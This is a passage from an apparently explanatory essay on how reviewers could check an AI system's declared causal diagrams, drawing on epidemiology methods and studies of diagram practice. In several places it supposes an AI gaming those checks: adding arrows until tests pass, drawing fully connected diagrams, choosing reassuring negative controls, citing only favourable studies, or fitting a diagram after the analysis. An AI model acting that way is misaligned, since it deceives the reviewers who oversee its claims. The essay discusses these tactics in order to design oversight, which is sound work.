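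The tests can work with a single fault, but researchers need to know where it started, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have started. That suits engineers who monitor a system continuously, but a survey of coffee drinkers contains no comparable information.

Researchers can also respond to a failed test by changing the diagram. *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023), a study of software projects, tested a diagram drawn from the literature. The diagram implied that a project's age and its communication were unrelated, but the data showed that they were related, so the researchers proposed an arrow from age to communication. This is a sensible use of the test, but a revised diagram will fit the data that prompted the revision. An AI could keep adding arrows until every test passed. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the AI tested its final diagram on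 data not used to draw it.

### What these tests cannot detect

An AI could avoid the tests by drawing an arrow between every pair of variables, as the coffee declaration does. A diagram with no missing arrows implies nothing that the data could contradict. There are six ways to connect all three pairs without a loop, one for each order of the variables, and the coffee data fit all six. Coffee comes before lung cancer in three of them. In those three, the risk ratio for coffee and lung cancer is 1 if smoking comes before coffee and 2.93 if it does not.

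DAGitty displays a message when a diagram implies no independences or only untestable ones. Textor says that diagrams with fewer arrows are generally easier to falsify, so following the advice to draw an arrow whenever there is any doubt generally makes a diagram harder to falsify.

The tests can also miss unmeasured confounders. Suppose coffee doubles everyone's risk of lung cancer, and all the abstainers but none of the coffee drinkers work in dusty jobs that also double it. Within each smoking group, drinkers and abstainers would have the same risk, as in the table. The confounder diagram would pass its test, and adjusting for smoking would give a ratio of 1, even though coffee doubled the risk. An exact match between the two effects would be very unlikely, but a rough match would be enough in a real study because sampling error could hide the difference.

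*Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) makes the general point that several explanations involving hidden variables can fit the same observational data. Researchers need something extra to choose between them, and the options the paper lists include negative controls and the order of events.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero but the suspected bias would still appear. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) distinguish negative control outcomes, which the supposed cause cannot affect, from negative control exposures, which cannot affect the outcome being studied. Either kind can detect confounding only if it shares the confounders that worry the researchers.

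Carrying matches would make a good negative control exposure for the coffee study. Smokers are more likely to carry them, as Textor notes, but carrying matches does not cause lung cancer. If people who carry matches still get more lung cancer after the researchers adjust for smoking as recorded in a questionnaire, the adjustment has probably missed some of the effect of smoking. It may have done so in the coffee analysis too. This check would be useful for the pooled cohorts of Zhu and colleagues, who suspected that their questionnaires had missed part of people's exposure to smoke.

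*Spotlight influenza*, a vaccine study of elderly people in Finland, used hospital admissions for acute respiratory infection outside the flu season as a negative control outcome, which a flu vaccine should not affect. If vaccinated people have fewer of these admissions, they were probably healthier to begin with. The researchers considered remaining confounding unlikely if the confidence interval for the adjusted ratio included 1, the value for no difference.

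Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, give reasons for more caution. A study can't prove that an association is exactly zero, and a small bias in the control comparison may accompany a large bias in the main one. Two biases can also cancel out, leaving no association in the control comparison. If there is an association, it could come from measurement error or missing data instead of confounding. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* concludes more firmly that researchers must reject a method as biased if it finds an effect where none is possible. Its example is infection within ten days of a COVID-19 vaccination, before the vaccine could have had any effect. That seems right as a warning about the method, but it doesn't show how large the error is in the main result.

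Data cannot confirm that a negative control shares the relevant confounders, so this has to be assumed. According to Bots and colleagues, in a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% explained why they expected the biases to be shared, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias they were looking for. An AI that chose its own negative control could pick one that the relevant confounder does not affect, and the result would look reassuring. Still, most people can follow the reasoning behind the flu example without training in statistics, but they would need it to follow a list of conditional independences.

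### The order of events

A cause must come before its effect, so dates can rule out arrows that independence tests cannot. Suppose a study recorded whether people smoked at 16 and whether they drank coffee at 25. Coffee at 25 cannot have caused smoking at 16, so the mediator diagram is impossible for these two variables and the ratio of 2.93 cannot be interpreted causally.

Knowing the direction of one arrow can also settle others. In a seven-arrow diagram from *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023), the independences alone determine the direction of two arrows, but sorting the variables into earlier and later groups raises the number to six. Studies that follow people over many years often provide this ordering.

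*Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) explains that timing forbids arrows from later variables to earlier ones but does not determine which pairs are connected. Timing also does not rule out hidden common causes, such as a stressful childhood that leads people both to smoke at 16 and to drink coffee at 25.

These checks work only if the variables have dates. Smoking and coffee drinking can each last for decades, and drinking coffee at 25 could influence smoking at 35. An AI that declares only "smoking → coffee" has not specified when the smoking or the coffee drinking took place. A reviewer can ask for the dates without knowing anything about lung cancer, and can often check them against the data collection dates given in the study.

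## Would the Bradford Hill criteria serve reviewers better?

The order of events is also one of nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding whether an association is causal. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* (Fedak, Bernal and colleagues, 2015) calls Hill's list the most frequently cited framework for causal inference in epidemiological studies. The list needs no diagrams or formulas, so a reviewer with no training might find it easier to use than a declared causal diagram.

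### Hill's nine viewpoints

*The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) was a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine, who often had little evidence except an association, such as more respiratory illness among workers in a dusty trade. Hill suggested nine aspects of an association to consider before calling it causal.

| Viewpoint | What it asks | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers not exposed to tar or mineral oils |
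| Consistency | Have different people found the association in different places and by different methods? | 36 studies linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Is the association limited to particular people and particular diseases? | Nickel refiners had high death rates from two cancers but not from other causes |
| Temporality | Did the supposed cause come first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or the early disease may change the diet |
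| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of cigarettes smoked |
| Plausibility | Does the claim make biological sense? | Nobody in the eighteenth century could explain the sweeps' cancers |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit the known facts about the disease? | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when people remove the supposed cause? | A factory reduces its dust, or people stop smoking |
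| Analogy | Does something similar have a similar effect? | After thalidomide, weaker evidence against another drug in pregnancy would be enough |

In the lecture, Hill rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" and warned that no viewpoint on the list is conclusive or indispensable, so the list was not meant as a test to pass or fail. Hill's main example of inferring causation without several of the viewpoints was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when national death rates implied about one death. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the expected number was a fraction of one. Hill knew of no parallel study, nobody had identified the substance responsible, and animal experiments had offered no support until shortly before the lecture. Hill still doubted that anyone would hesitate to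 accept the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

Aronson argues in *When I use a word . . . Austin Bradford Hill’s viewpoints* that temporality is the only true criterion of the nine. It can refute a causal claim but does little to confirm one. By analogy, a similar effect from a similar drug supports a claim, but the lack of such an effect means little.

Hill meant all nine criteria to help answer one question, whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us" that is at least as likely as cause and effect. A reviewer who asks this comes close to asking for a rival diagram.

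### Smoking, lung cancer and Fisher's explanation

The statistician Ronald Fisher did have another way of explaining the link between smoking and lung cancer. Perhaps some people inherit a constitution that inclines them both to smoke and to develop the disease:

Smoking ← Inherited constitution → Lung cancer

This has the same structure as the simplest coffee diagram, except that nobody could measure the confounder, so nobody could adjust for it. Independence tests could not refute it either, because researchers had recorded only smoking and lung cancer, and it does not imply that the two are independent.

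Hill's answer relied on the strength of the association and its gradient. Among doctors who did not smoke, 0.07 per 1,000 died of lung cancer each year. The rate was 0.57 among those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked more, which is 32 times the rate for non-smokers. A hidden factor that explained these figures would have to be closely linked to the number of cigarettes people smoked, and Hill argued that such a factor should be easy to detect. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had already put a similar argument into mathematical form in 1959, in a forerunner of the E-value. The association with coronary thrombosis was much weaker, since smokers died of it at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Hill thought causation likely there too, but found it much easier to imagine diet or lack of exercise as the real cause.

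This made Fisher's explanation harder to believe but did not refute it, since an inherited trait could also influence how much people smoke. Scientists rejected it in the 1950s because of the trend over time, according to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016). Lung cancer had become more common within a few decades, after smoking became widespread. If Fisher had been right, lung cancer would have stayed rare even as people with the inherited tendency took up smoking, because a mutation could not have spread through the population quickly enough to make such people more common. Researchers later tested the explanation more directly by comparing identical twins of whom only one smoked, and reported in 1996 that lung cancer was more common among the smokers.

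The trend implied that something new in the environment was causing lung cancer, but it took other evidence to show that it was cigarettes. Pathologists had found abnormal cells in smokers' lungs, experimenters had tested tobacco tar on animals' skin, and cancers among chimney sweeps had shown that tar could cause cancer in people.

### What later methods make of the list

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compares Hill's viewpoints with three later approaches: causal diagrams, sufficient-cause models and GRADE. A sufficient-cause model draws each way of getting a disease as a pie, whose slices are factors that together are enough to cause it. Every pie for tuberculosis includes the bacterium and at least one other factor. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. Randomised trials start at "high" and other studies at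 "low". The rating then goes up for reasons such as a large effect and down for reasons such as inconsistent results.

The main example is whether drinking alcohol leads to active tuberculosis, with overcrowded housing as a confounder. Comparison with causal diagrams supports two of the criteria, experiment and temporality. A diagram shows why randomisation helps, since overcrowding cannot influence who drinks if chance decides it. A diagram can also show that undiagnosed tuberculosis might lead people to drink by marginalising them. A study that asked about drinking only after the diagnosis could mistake this for an effect of alcohol.

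A causal diagram makes the plausibility criterion more definite. Researchers draw the steps from alcohol to weaker immunity and from weaker immunity to tuberculosis, rather than just saying that the claim makes biological sense. Anyone who disagrees can then say which step is wrong.

Consistency covers both explained and unexplained differences between studies. Alcohol might have a different effect in a population where HIV is common, because HIV also weakens immunity. That difference has an explanation, so it doesn't count against causation. Unexplained differences are a reason for doubt, and reviewers using GRADE lower their rating of the evidence for them. They don't raise it when studies agree, because the studies may all share the same bias.

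Specificity is rare, because most diseases have several causes and most causes have several effects. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest using negative controls instead. To test whether drinking causes tuberculosis, they offer head lice as a hypothetical control, because overcrowding spreads lice but drinking does not. Good controls are hard to find. Smoking, air pollution, homelessness and malnutrition are all associated with overcrowding, but none would work as a control because each may also affect tuberculosis.

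The biological gradient criterion loses much of its value because a confounder that rises with the exposure will also produce a gradient. Shimonovich and colleagues found no clear use for the coherence or analogy criteria.

Strength needs the most care because, as the sufficient-cause model shows, it depends partly on how common the other causes of the disease are. Suppose a solvent causes 10 extra cases of lung cancer per 1,000 people. For the non-smokers in the coffee example, it would double the risk, from 10 to 20 per 1,000. For the smokers, it would raise the risk by only a tenth, from 100 to 110. The association would be much weaker among the smokers, even though the solvent does the same amount of harm to both groups.

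A confounded association can also be strong. The ratio of 2.93 for coffee and lung cancer falls within the range of 2 to 5 that GRADE treats as large, although smoking accounts for all of it. The false claim that coffee causes lung cancer meets several of Hill's other viewpoints too:

- **Consistency.** The association will recur wherever smokers drink more coffee than non-smokers do, so studies in ten countries could agree on the same wrong answer.
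- **Temporality.** People drink coffee for years before the cancer appears.
- **Biological gradient.** The risk rises with each daily cup in the studies that Jabbari and colleagues combined, as one would expect if heavier smokers drink more coffee.
- **Plausibility.** Roasting coffee produces traces of acrylamide, a chemical that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

Hill knew that repeating a study could repeat its error, and gave an example from research on whether domestic crises bring on perforated ulcers. Researchers might compare ulcer patients with people admitted for a hernia operation. Someone whose marriage has just collapsed must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but can put off having a hernia repaired. Recent crises will therefore be more common among the ulcer patients even if crises do not cause ulcers, and repeating the study will not remove this bias. Hill gave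 more weight to similar results "reached in quite different ways".

### The 2016 dispute over causal diagrams

By 2016, some epidemiologists thought their field relied too heavily on diagrams and related methods. One of them had already written *Can counterfactual theory be a complete theory of causality* (Vandenbroucke, 2012), which calls these methods "a thinking hygiene" for individual studies and argues that scientists accept a cause only after combining very diverse kinds of knowledge.

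Vandenbroucke and colleagues developed this argument in 2016. Their best point is that the value of evidence depends on what else is known. Time trends are very weak evidence of causation by themselves, yet they ruled out Fisher's explanation. Anyone who graded studies by how closely they resembled an ideal experiment would have put the trends near the bottom. Vandenbroucke and colleagues accept that diagrams help analyse single studies, but say that a single study almost never establishes a cause.

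They also object to requiring a precisely defined cause, as a declaration does through its estimand and the consistency assumption. Advocates of this requirement who find obesity too vague prefer to study something like an hour of strenuous exercise a day. But strenuous exercise is vague too, since running, boxing and rugby may have different effects, and so may sprinting and middle-distance running. This kind of precision has no natural stopping point, and it is sometimes unnecessary. Drugs lower blood pressure by several mechanisms, for example, but the benefit is largely the same. A reviewer who rejected every claim with a loosely defined cause would reject some sound ones.

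Krieger and Davey Smith (2016), in *The tale wagged by the DAG*, use the history of pellagra to argue that a causal diagram gives no help in working out which important variable is missing from it. Pellagra was common in orphanages in the American South in the early twentieth century. One theory was that infected children brought it in, and another was that the orphanages served contaminated corn, but neither could easily explain why the staff stayed well. Joseph Goldberger proposed that the children were ill because their food, mostly corn mush, lacked something that the staff got from a more varied diet. Researchers later identified the missing substance as niacin (vitamin B3). Krieger and Davey Smith argue that no diagram could have supplied Goldberger's idea.

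Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that nobody claims otherwise. Researchers use diagrams to record what they already know and to work out from it how to analyse their data. Daniel and colleagues draw all the pellagra theories in one diagram, with separate routes from the orphanage to the disease through contaminated food, stress and vitamin deficiency. They add that the critics have "cherry-picked" the successes of informal reasoning and left out its many failures. They also argue that formal methods help researchers combine studies, because pooling results is safer when everyone knows each study's question and assumptions.

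Daniel and colleagues say that their approach can handle time trends too, and the case against Fisher bears them out. It only needs one more variable:

Calendar year → Smoking ← Inherited constitution → Lung cancer

Smoking is a collider on this path, so the diagram predicts that lung cancer will be no more common in later years than in earlier ones, but the records showed an increase. The diagram also makes it easier to see that the argument depends on the assumption that nothing else about the later years, such as better diagnosis or dirtier air, explains the increase.

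Pellagra is a harder case for the defenders of diagrams. Daniel and colleagues could include vitamin deficiency in their diagram because Goldberger had already thought of it. Before he did, a careful team could have drawn every existing theory and still left out the true cause. Hill's criteria would not have supplied it either. But the healthy staff were a clue that both theories were incomplete, and a reviewer who kept asking for other explanations would have had a reason to keep looking.

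Despite the tone of their exchange, both sides accept that diagrams are useful within a study and that the knowledge behind them has to come from elsewhere. They still disagree about how far to trust experts who weigh mixed evidence without formal rules. Settling that would require counting the experts' failures as well as their famous successes.

### What happens when non-experts apply Hill

Hill's viewpoints are easier to read than a causal diagram. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* turns them into plain questions, such as whether independent studies in different populations have repeatedly found the association. It adds that they are not a checklist for proving causation.

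Reviewers who have answered the questions will have trouble reaching a verdict, because Hill gave no rule for combining the answers. Some researchers have made up their own. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* (2019) awards one point for each viewpoint and treats a total of 4 to 6 as moderate confidence and 7 to 9 as high. The coffee claim's five points would put it at moderate confidence. An advocate who could also make a case for coherence and analogy would raise the total to seven, which counts as high confidence.

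Other authors read the list in incompatible ways. *An epidemiological examination of the subluxation construct using Hill's criteria of causation* (2009), which assesses a theory used in chiropractic, calls the nine criteria "fundamental prerequisites", although Hill said that none was indispensable. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects* (2026), a review of possible psychiatric effects of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, describes evaluations based on Hill's criteria as "narrative and interpretative".

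Courts give some idea of what happens when people with a stake in the answer present Hill's list to non-experts. In the United States, a judge may hold a Daubert hearing to decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to be heard. Rosner (2015), a historian of public health who testifies for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits, reports that lawyers sometimes cite Hill's viewpoints at these hearings to get the other side's experts disqualified. An expert on the Welsh nickel refinery could have been disqualified this way, having no parallel study and no known agent to point to. Besides lending support to a false claim about coffee, Hill's list could therefore help to keep a true claim about nickel out of court.

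Aronson says that English courts typically treat an odds ratio of 2 as the threshold for a strong enough association, and that one court considered a link between certain contraceptive pills and thrombophlebitis, an inflammation of the veins, unproven because the ratio was lower. (For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio.) The usual reasoning is that if exposure more than doubles the risk, more than half the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it, so it probably caused any given case. This works only if the whole association is causal. In the coffee example, the same reasoning would lead a court to attribute about two-thirds of the drinkers' cases to coffee, when it caused none of them. Hill's own example of coronary thrombosis, where the ratio was no more than 2, would have failed to meet the threshold.

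Hill's list would be a poor replacement for a causal diagram. None of the nine viewpoints addresses what the researchers adjusted for. Hill's broader question about other explanations covers confounding, but it helps only a reviewer who can think of the confounder. A declared diagram at least gives the reviewer specific arrows and omissions to ask about.

The list has the advantage of covering the whole body of evidence. A diagram doesn't show how well supported its arrows are. By 1964, 36 studies supported the arrow from smoking to lung cancer, but it looks the same as the arrow from smoking to coffee, which might be a guess.

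### Evidence for individual arrows

Reviewers could combine the two tools by having the AI give evidence for each important arrow in its diagram and using Hill's viewpoints as their questions. For the arrow from smoking to coffee, they could ask whether smoking usually comes first, whether heavier smokers drink more coffee, and whether people who give up smoking cut down on coffee. Shimonovich and colleagues point to an existing method, ESC-DAGs, for building diagrams from a systematic synthesis of evidence.

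The most persuasive support for an arrow comes from triangulation, testing the same claim with methods that have different weaknesses. Krieger and Davey Smith illustrate it with the claim that smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight. Ordinary observational studies find that smokers have lighter babies, but poverty or another confounder could explain this. Several other study designs address confounding in different ways.

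| Comparison | Result | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers' smoking with fathers' smoking | The mother's smoking has a much stronger association with birthweight | The two may not share confounders to the same extent |
| Siblings, where the mother smoked in only one pregnancy | The baby exposed to smoking is lighter on average | Something else may have changed between the pregnancies |
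| Babies of identical twins, where only one twin smokes | The smoker's baby is lighter | The twins may differ in other ways |
| Mothers with and without a gene variant linked to heavier smoking | Babies of mothers with the variant are lighter, but only if the mother smokes | The variant may affect birthweight by another route |
| American states with different cigarette taxes | Smoking lowers birthweight | The taxes may go along with other differences between states |
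| Randomised trials of help to stop smoking | Babies are heavier in the group offered help | The help may have other benefits |

Each result could have a non-causal explanation, but a different one for each result. For the claim to be false, several unrelated errors would have to bias the results in the same direction and by similar amounts. A reviewer can follow that argument without knowing how to conduct the studies. Agreement between different methods is also a better form of consistency than ten repetitions of the same survey, which is why Hill gave it more weight.

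An AI could still list only the studies that favour its arrow. Reviewers could make such omissions harder to hide by asking it to report results by type of study design and to say which designs found no effect or have not been tried. They would still need a literature search that the AI did not control.

Missing arrows are a bigger difficulty. Hill wrote the viewpoints for people who had already found an association and wanted to know whether it was causal, so the viewpoints give little help with a missing arrow, which is a claim that one thing has no effect on another. A reviewer would have to rely more on independence tests and on studies large enough to have detected an effect that mattered.

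Asking nine questions about each of 20 arrows would also produce 180 answers, more than most reviewers would read. The AI could begin with the arrows that would change its conclusion if they were wrong. In the coffee example, that is the arrow from smoking to coffee, so one good study of which habit people take up first would help the reviewer more than another study of smoking and lung cancer.

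## What happened when scientists were asked to draw their assumptions?

Health researchers have published causal diagrams for more than twenty years, and their journals offer the closest existing test of the requirement. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined the diagrams in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. They found 66 studies that published diagrams, 72 in total, and used them to choose which variables to adjust for. For each diagram, they recorded where the arrows came from and when the researchers drew it, then compared the variables it implied adjusting for with those the study adjusted for.

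The authors cited published evidence for the arrows in only 11 of the 72 diagrams (15%). For another 11 they mentioned supporting evidence but cited none, and for the remaining 50 (70%) they gave no basis. They reported using expert knowledge for 11 diagrams. They said they drew 26 diagrams (36%) at the design stage and did not say when they drew the other 46, some of which may also have been early. In 39 cases (54%), the analysis did not match the diagram.

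Deng and Du left out studies whose diagrams they could not obtain, so these figures cover only authors who were willing to show their assumptions. Those authors also published in journals with some of the strictest standards in medicine, so practice elsewhere is unlikely to be better.

### What the mismatches show

Some of the 39 analyses left out a confounder, some adjusted for something extra, and a few did both. Of the 67 diagrams that identified confounders, 19 belonged to analyses that did not adjust for all of them. In 15 of these cases the data were missing, and in the other 4 the authors explained their decision. This kind of mismatch is less worrying, because when researchers draw a confounder they have no data on, readers learn of a gap they might never have noticed.

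It is harder to excuse the 23 cases in which researchers adjusted for something that their diagram gave them no reason to adjust for. Seven of these involved variables that were not in the diagram, and 16 involved variables that were not confounders. Adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome can be harmless or even make the estimate more precise, but adjusting for a mediator or a collider can bias the result. Deng and Du do not report how many of the 16 cases were of each type. They also did not examine whether the mismatches changed the results, so it is unknown how many of the departures counted in the 54% figure led to a wrong answer.

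Two outsiders found these departures just by comparing one part of each paper with another, which is encouraging for the proposed requirement. Without a published diagram, they would have had nothing to compare the analysis with. A reviewer can ask why a variable is in the analysis but not in the diagram without having any opinion about the medicine.

Discouragingly, peer reviewers and editors approved these papers despite the mismatches between diagrams and analyses. They may have noticed some mismatches and accepted the reasons, particularly where data were missing. But publishing a diagram did not guarantee that the analysis would follow it. An AI's declared diagram would not guarantee this either, unless a person or program were assigned to compare it with the analysis.

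### How earlier diagrams compare

In *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal diagrams. Only 21% of the articles stated an estimand, and 49% reported the adjustment set that the diagram implied. In 38%, readers could not see the diagram, and the article might say only that one had been used to select confounders. Of the 144 articles with a diagram available, 8 (6%) cited a source for any of the arrows.

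The rise from 6% to 15% may not reflect progress, because the 234 articles came from 152 journals of all kinds, while the later figure comes from four of the most prestigious. In *The use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) in physical activity and nutrition* (Esteves, Santos and colleagues, 2025), which covers work up to 2024, 78% of 110 studies made the diagram available and 55% did not explain how it was built. Nine of the 96 diagrams contained a loop, so they were not valid causal diagrams. Researchers are tempted to draw loops when two things influence each other, as food intake and body weight do. The usual remedy is to split each variable by date, so that this year's intake affects next year's weight, which affects intake the year after.

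Many diagrams also left out unmeasured confounders. In *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research*, Watson, Hickman and colleagues (2023) found 19 studies of surgical patients that included a diagram. Three drew unmeasured variables and discussed what these meant for the results. Seven mentioned such variables in the text but not in the diagram, and six never mentioned them.

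The typical diagram that Tennant and colleagues examined had 12 variables and 29 arrows, though the largest had 28 variables and the most crowded had 99 arrows. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so 29 arrows leave 37 pairs unconnected. Only four of the 144 diagrams connected every pair. Tennant and colleagues suggest that researchers leave arrows out because they are reluctant to declare a cause without strong evidence, and because a crowded diagram is hard to read. Their team miscounted the variables or arrows in 39% of the diagrams on the first attempt, which suggests that lay readers would also make mistakes.

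This reluctance can do real damage. Suppose a cautious researcher draws the coffee diagram without an arrow from smoking to coffee, having found no good study of the matter:

Coffee → Lung cancer ← Smoking

In this diagram, smoking is no longer a confounder, so there is nothing to adjust for and the risk ratio of 2.93 becomes the estimated effect of coffee. Checking the diagram against the data could have exposed the mistake. The diagram implies that smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to drink coffee, but in the table 80% of smokers drink it and only 20% of non-smokers do. None of the 234 articles reported testing a diagram against its data.

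### Most studies have no diagram

These failings need to be compared with what researchers do when they draw no diagram. *Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies* (Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) sampled 623 studies published in 2003, 2013 and 2023 in ten high-impact medical and epidemiological journals.

| How the authors chose confounders | Share of studies |
|---|---|
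| Gave a list without justification | 45.1% |
| Chose variables already known to be associated with the outcome | 22.3% |
| Applied a statistical rule | 19.4% |
| Used a causal model, usually a diagram | 6.7% |
| Did not adjust, or did not specify the confounders | 6.4% |

Neither a known association with the outcome nor a statistical rule can reliably distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Body weight, the mediator in the red meat example, would qualify as a confounder under the second method in the table and under one of the most common statistical rules, which selects any variable that changes the estimate.

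None of the 228 studies from 2003 used a causal model, compared with 37 of the 164 from 2023 (23%). Over the same period, the share with no justification fell only from 49% to 41%. The choice of variables can matter a great deal. *Let's DAG in* (2025), a paper for behavioural ecologists, describes a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets and got very different results, some in opposite directions. One of the main reasons was that the teams had put different variables into their models. The rate of mismatches among published diagrams is high partly because readers can spot contradictions only when researchers state their reasons.

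### Why researchers find it hard

Lack of training explains some of this. In 2019, Barnard-Mayers, Childs and colleagues recruited 400 health researchers on Twitter and surveyed them for *Assessing Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices towards Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*. More than two-thirds had formal training in causal diagrams. Only half of all respondents correctly said that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, including 58% of those with training and 35% of those without. Volunteers for such a survey are probably more interested in diagrams than most of their colleagues, so the true figures may be lower.

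In another question, respondents chose which of two small diagrams would allow researchers to estimate the effect of post-traumatic stress disorder on suicide without error. Most (62%) picked the intended answer. That answer later turned out to need a strong extra assumption, and Barnard-Mayers and colleagues concluded that neither choice was exactly correct. They called for more research into how well researchers, themselves included, understand complex diagrams.

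Respondents said that the hardest part of building a diagram was deciding which arrows to omit. About 60% used diagrams at least sometimes, but only a fifth of these users built them systematically, from a literature review or expert consensus. The rest relied on informal reading and conversation, or reused a published diagram.

Existing guidance would not have helped the scientists much. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* (Poppe, Steen and colleagues, 2024) found only 11 guides to building a causal diagram. The guides with specific steps start by defining the cause and the outcome, adding their common causes, and then adding the common causes of every other pair of variables. In most, the next step is to draw a few arrows and add more wherever an effect seems plausible. In others, it is to join every pair and remove arrows one at a time. This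 second approach suits a declaration better because it can produce a written reason for each missing arrow.

None of the 11 guides explained how to consult experts, and only one, the evidence-synthesis method ESC-DAGs, explained how to search the literature. Watson and colleagues scored their 19 surgical studies against ESC-DAGs. Fifteen of the studies had appeared after its publication, but none cited it or documented a structured search of earlier research. *Reflection on modern methods* (2022) offers lessons on consulting experts from a workshop where patients, clinicians, researchers and health service commissioners drew diagrams about online medical consultations.

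Researchers also have a reason not to publish their diagrams, because a diagram gives critics something definite to attack. Barnard-Mayers and colleagues had heard this fear from their own colleagues, and Tennant and colleagues suspect that it explains some of the missing diagrams. This is an argument for making the declaration compulsory, since researchers with the most to hide can decline under a voluntary system. In the survey, about twice as many people who rarely or never used diagrams as regular users said that a requirement from journals or funders would help them adopt diagrams.

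At workshops described in *Lost without a cause* (2023), researchers also objected that they could not draw a perfect diagram. The organisers agreed, but replied that a careful diagram at least shows what its authors assumed and which variables the next study should measure.

### Diagrams drawn after the analysis

A diagram is supposed to guide the analysis. *Deconfounding confounding part 2* (2017), a guide in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, states that researchers must draw their assumptions before they reach conclusions. Poppe and colleagues recommend drawing the diagram before designing the study, or at the latest before analysing the data.

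One reason is that the diagram shows which data to collect. In their example, a team wants to know whether a week of exercise improves older people's working memory the next day. Sleep quality before that week may affect both exercise and memory, which would make it a confounder. Sleep on the last night of the week comes after the exercise and could be a mediator. If the team draws the diagram first, it will know to ask about the earlier sleep. Some of the 15 analyses that lacked data on a known confounder might have avoided the problem this way, if the researchers could still have collected more data.

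The order also matters because a diagram can be made to fit. Imagine an analyst who has the coffee data and would like coffee to be harmful. The analyst reports the raw risk ratio of 2.93 and then draws the mediator diagram:

Coffee → Smoking → Lung cancer

This diagram calls for no adjustment, so it agrees perfectly with the analysis, and it passes the same independence test as the true one.

A match between diagram and analysis is reassuring only if the diagram was drawn first. Deng and Du examined 72 diagrams and found that 33 matched their analyses, but if a diagram is undated, readers cannot tell whether it guided the analysis or was drawn afterward to justify it. A mismatch caused by missing data may even be a good sign, because an author fitting the diagram to the analysis would have had no reason to include a confounder the study never measured.

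A diagram drawn late may be an honest record of what the researchers had in mind all along. But they will know the results by then, and may find some arrows more plausible than they did before.

An AI system could quickly draw and discard dozens of diagrams, so a date on the final version would be little evidence that the diagram wasn't chosen to fit the data, unless the date came before the system had access to the data. Even that would not be enough for a claim based on published studies, because the system may have learned their results during training. The date would then show only that the system had not changed its diagram since the dispute began.

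### Which rules would have caught which failures

Three rules would have dealt with most of the problems in the leading journals, although each leaves a way round it.

| Failure | Diagrams affected (of 72) | Rule | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated basis for the arrows | 50 | Give a source for each arrow | Weak sources, and unexplained missing arrows |
| No stated date | 46 | Register a dated diagram before seeing the data | A diagram by someone who already knows the results |
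| Analysis does not match the diagram | 39 | Compare the two automatically | A diagram fitted to the analysis |

The automatic comparison takes the least effort, and software such as DAGassist can already do it. It would flag mismatches caused by missing data as well as unexplained additions, so the rule should require an explanation for each mismatch rather than forbid mismatches. Tennant and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate from the diagram's adjustment set, or the nearest available set, separately from any estimate the researchers prefer. Readers could then see how much departing from the diagram changed the estimate, information that Deng and Du lacked.

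Requiring a source for each arrow is less straightforward. Tennant and colleagues say these citations are arguably unnecessary, since an arrow allows for an effect of any size, and would rather have researchers justify the arrows they omit. Their reasoning holds for whether an arrow should exist, but its direction can matter just as much, as it does between coffee and smoking. An AI should therefore explain its choice for every pair of variables, whether or not it draws an arrow between them. Esteves and colleagues found a few studies that came close, with decision logs linking individual arrows to the literature. A complete log for 12 variables would have 66 entries, which is a lot of work for a research team but very little for an AI.

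Source quality is a harder problem. Poppe and colleagues warn that earlier studies may have picked their variables without any causal reasoning, and nearly half of the studies that Correia and colleagues sampled did not justify their choices. An AI that cites such a study for the arrow from smoking to coffee may be citing only a correlation. A reviewer who opens the reference can at least check whether the study recorded which habit came first.

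## Can non-experts use a causal diagram?

Most reviewers of an AI's causal claim would know less about causal diagrams than the scientists who struggled to draw them. Psychologists have tested people with no special training, mostly to see whether a diagram helps with everyday decisions such as how to lose weight or save for retirement, and the results are mixed. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) report in *Causal information changes how we reason* that people readily use causal information about invented subjects, but that it can make their decisions worse on familiar ones such as health and money.

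### Small diagrams and large ones

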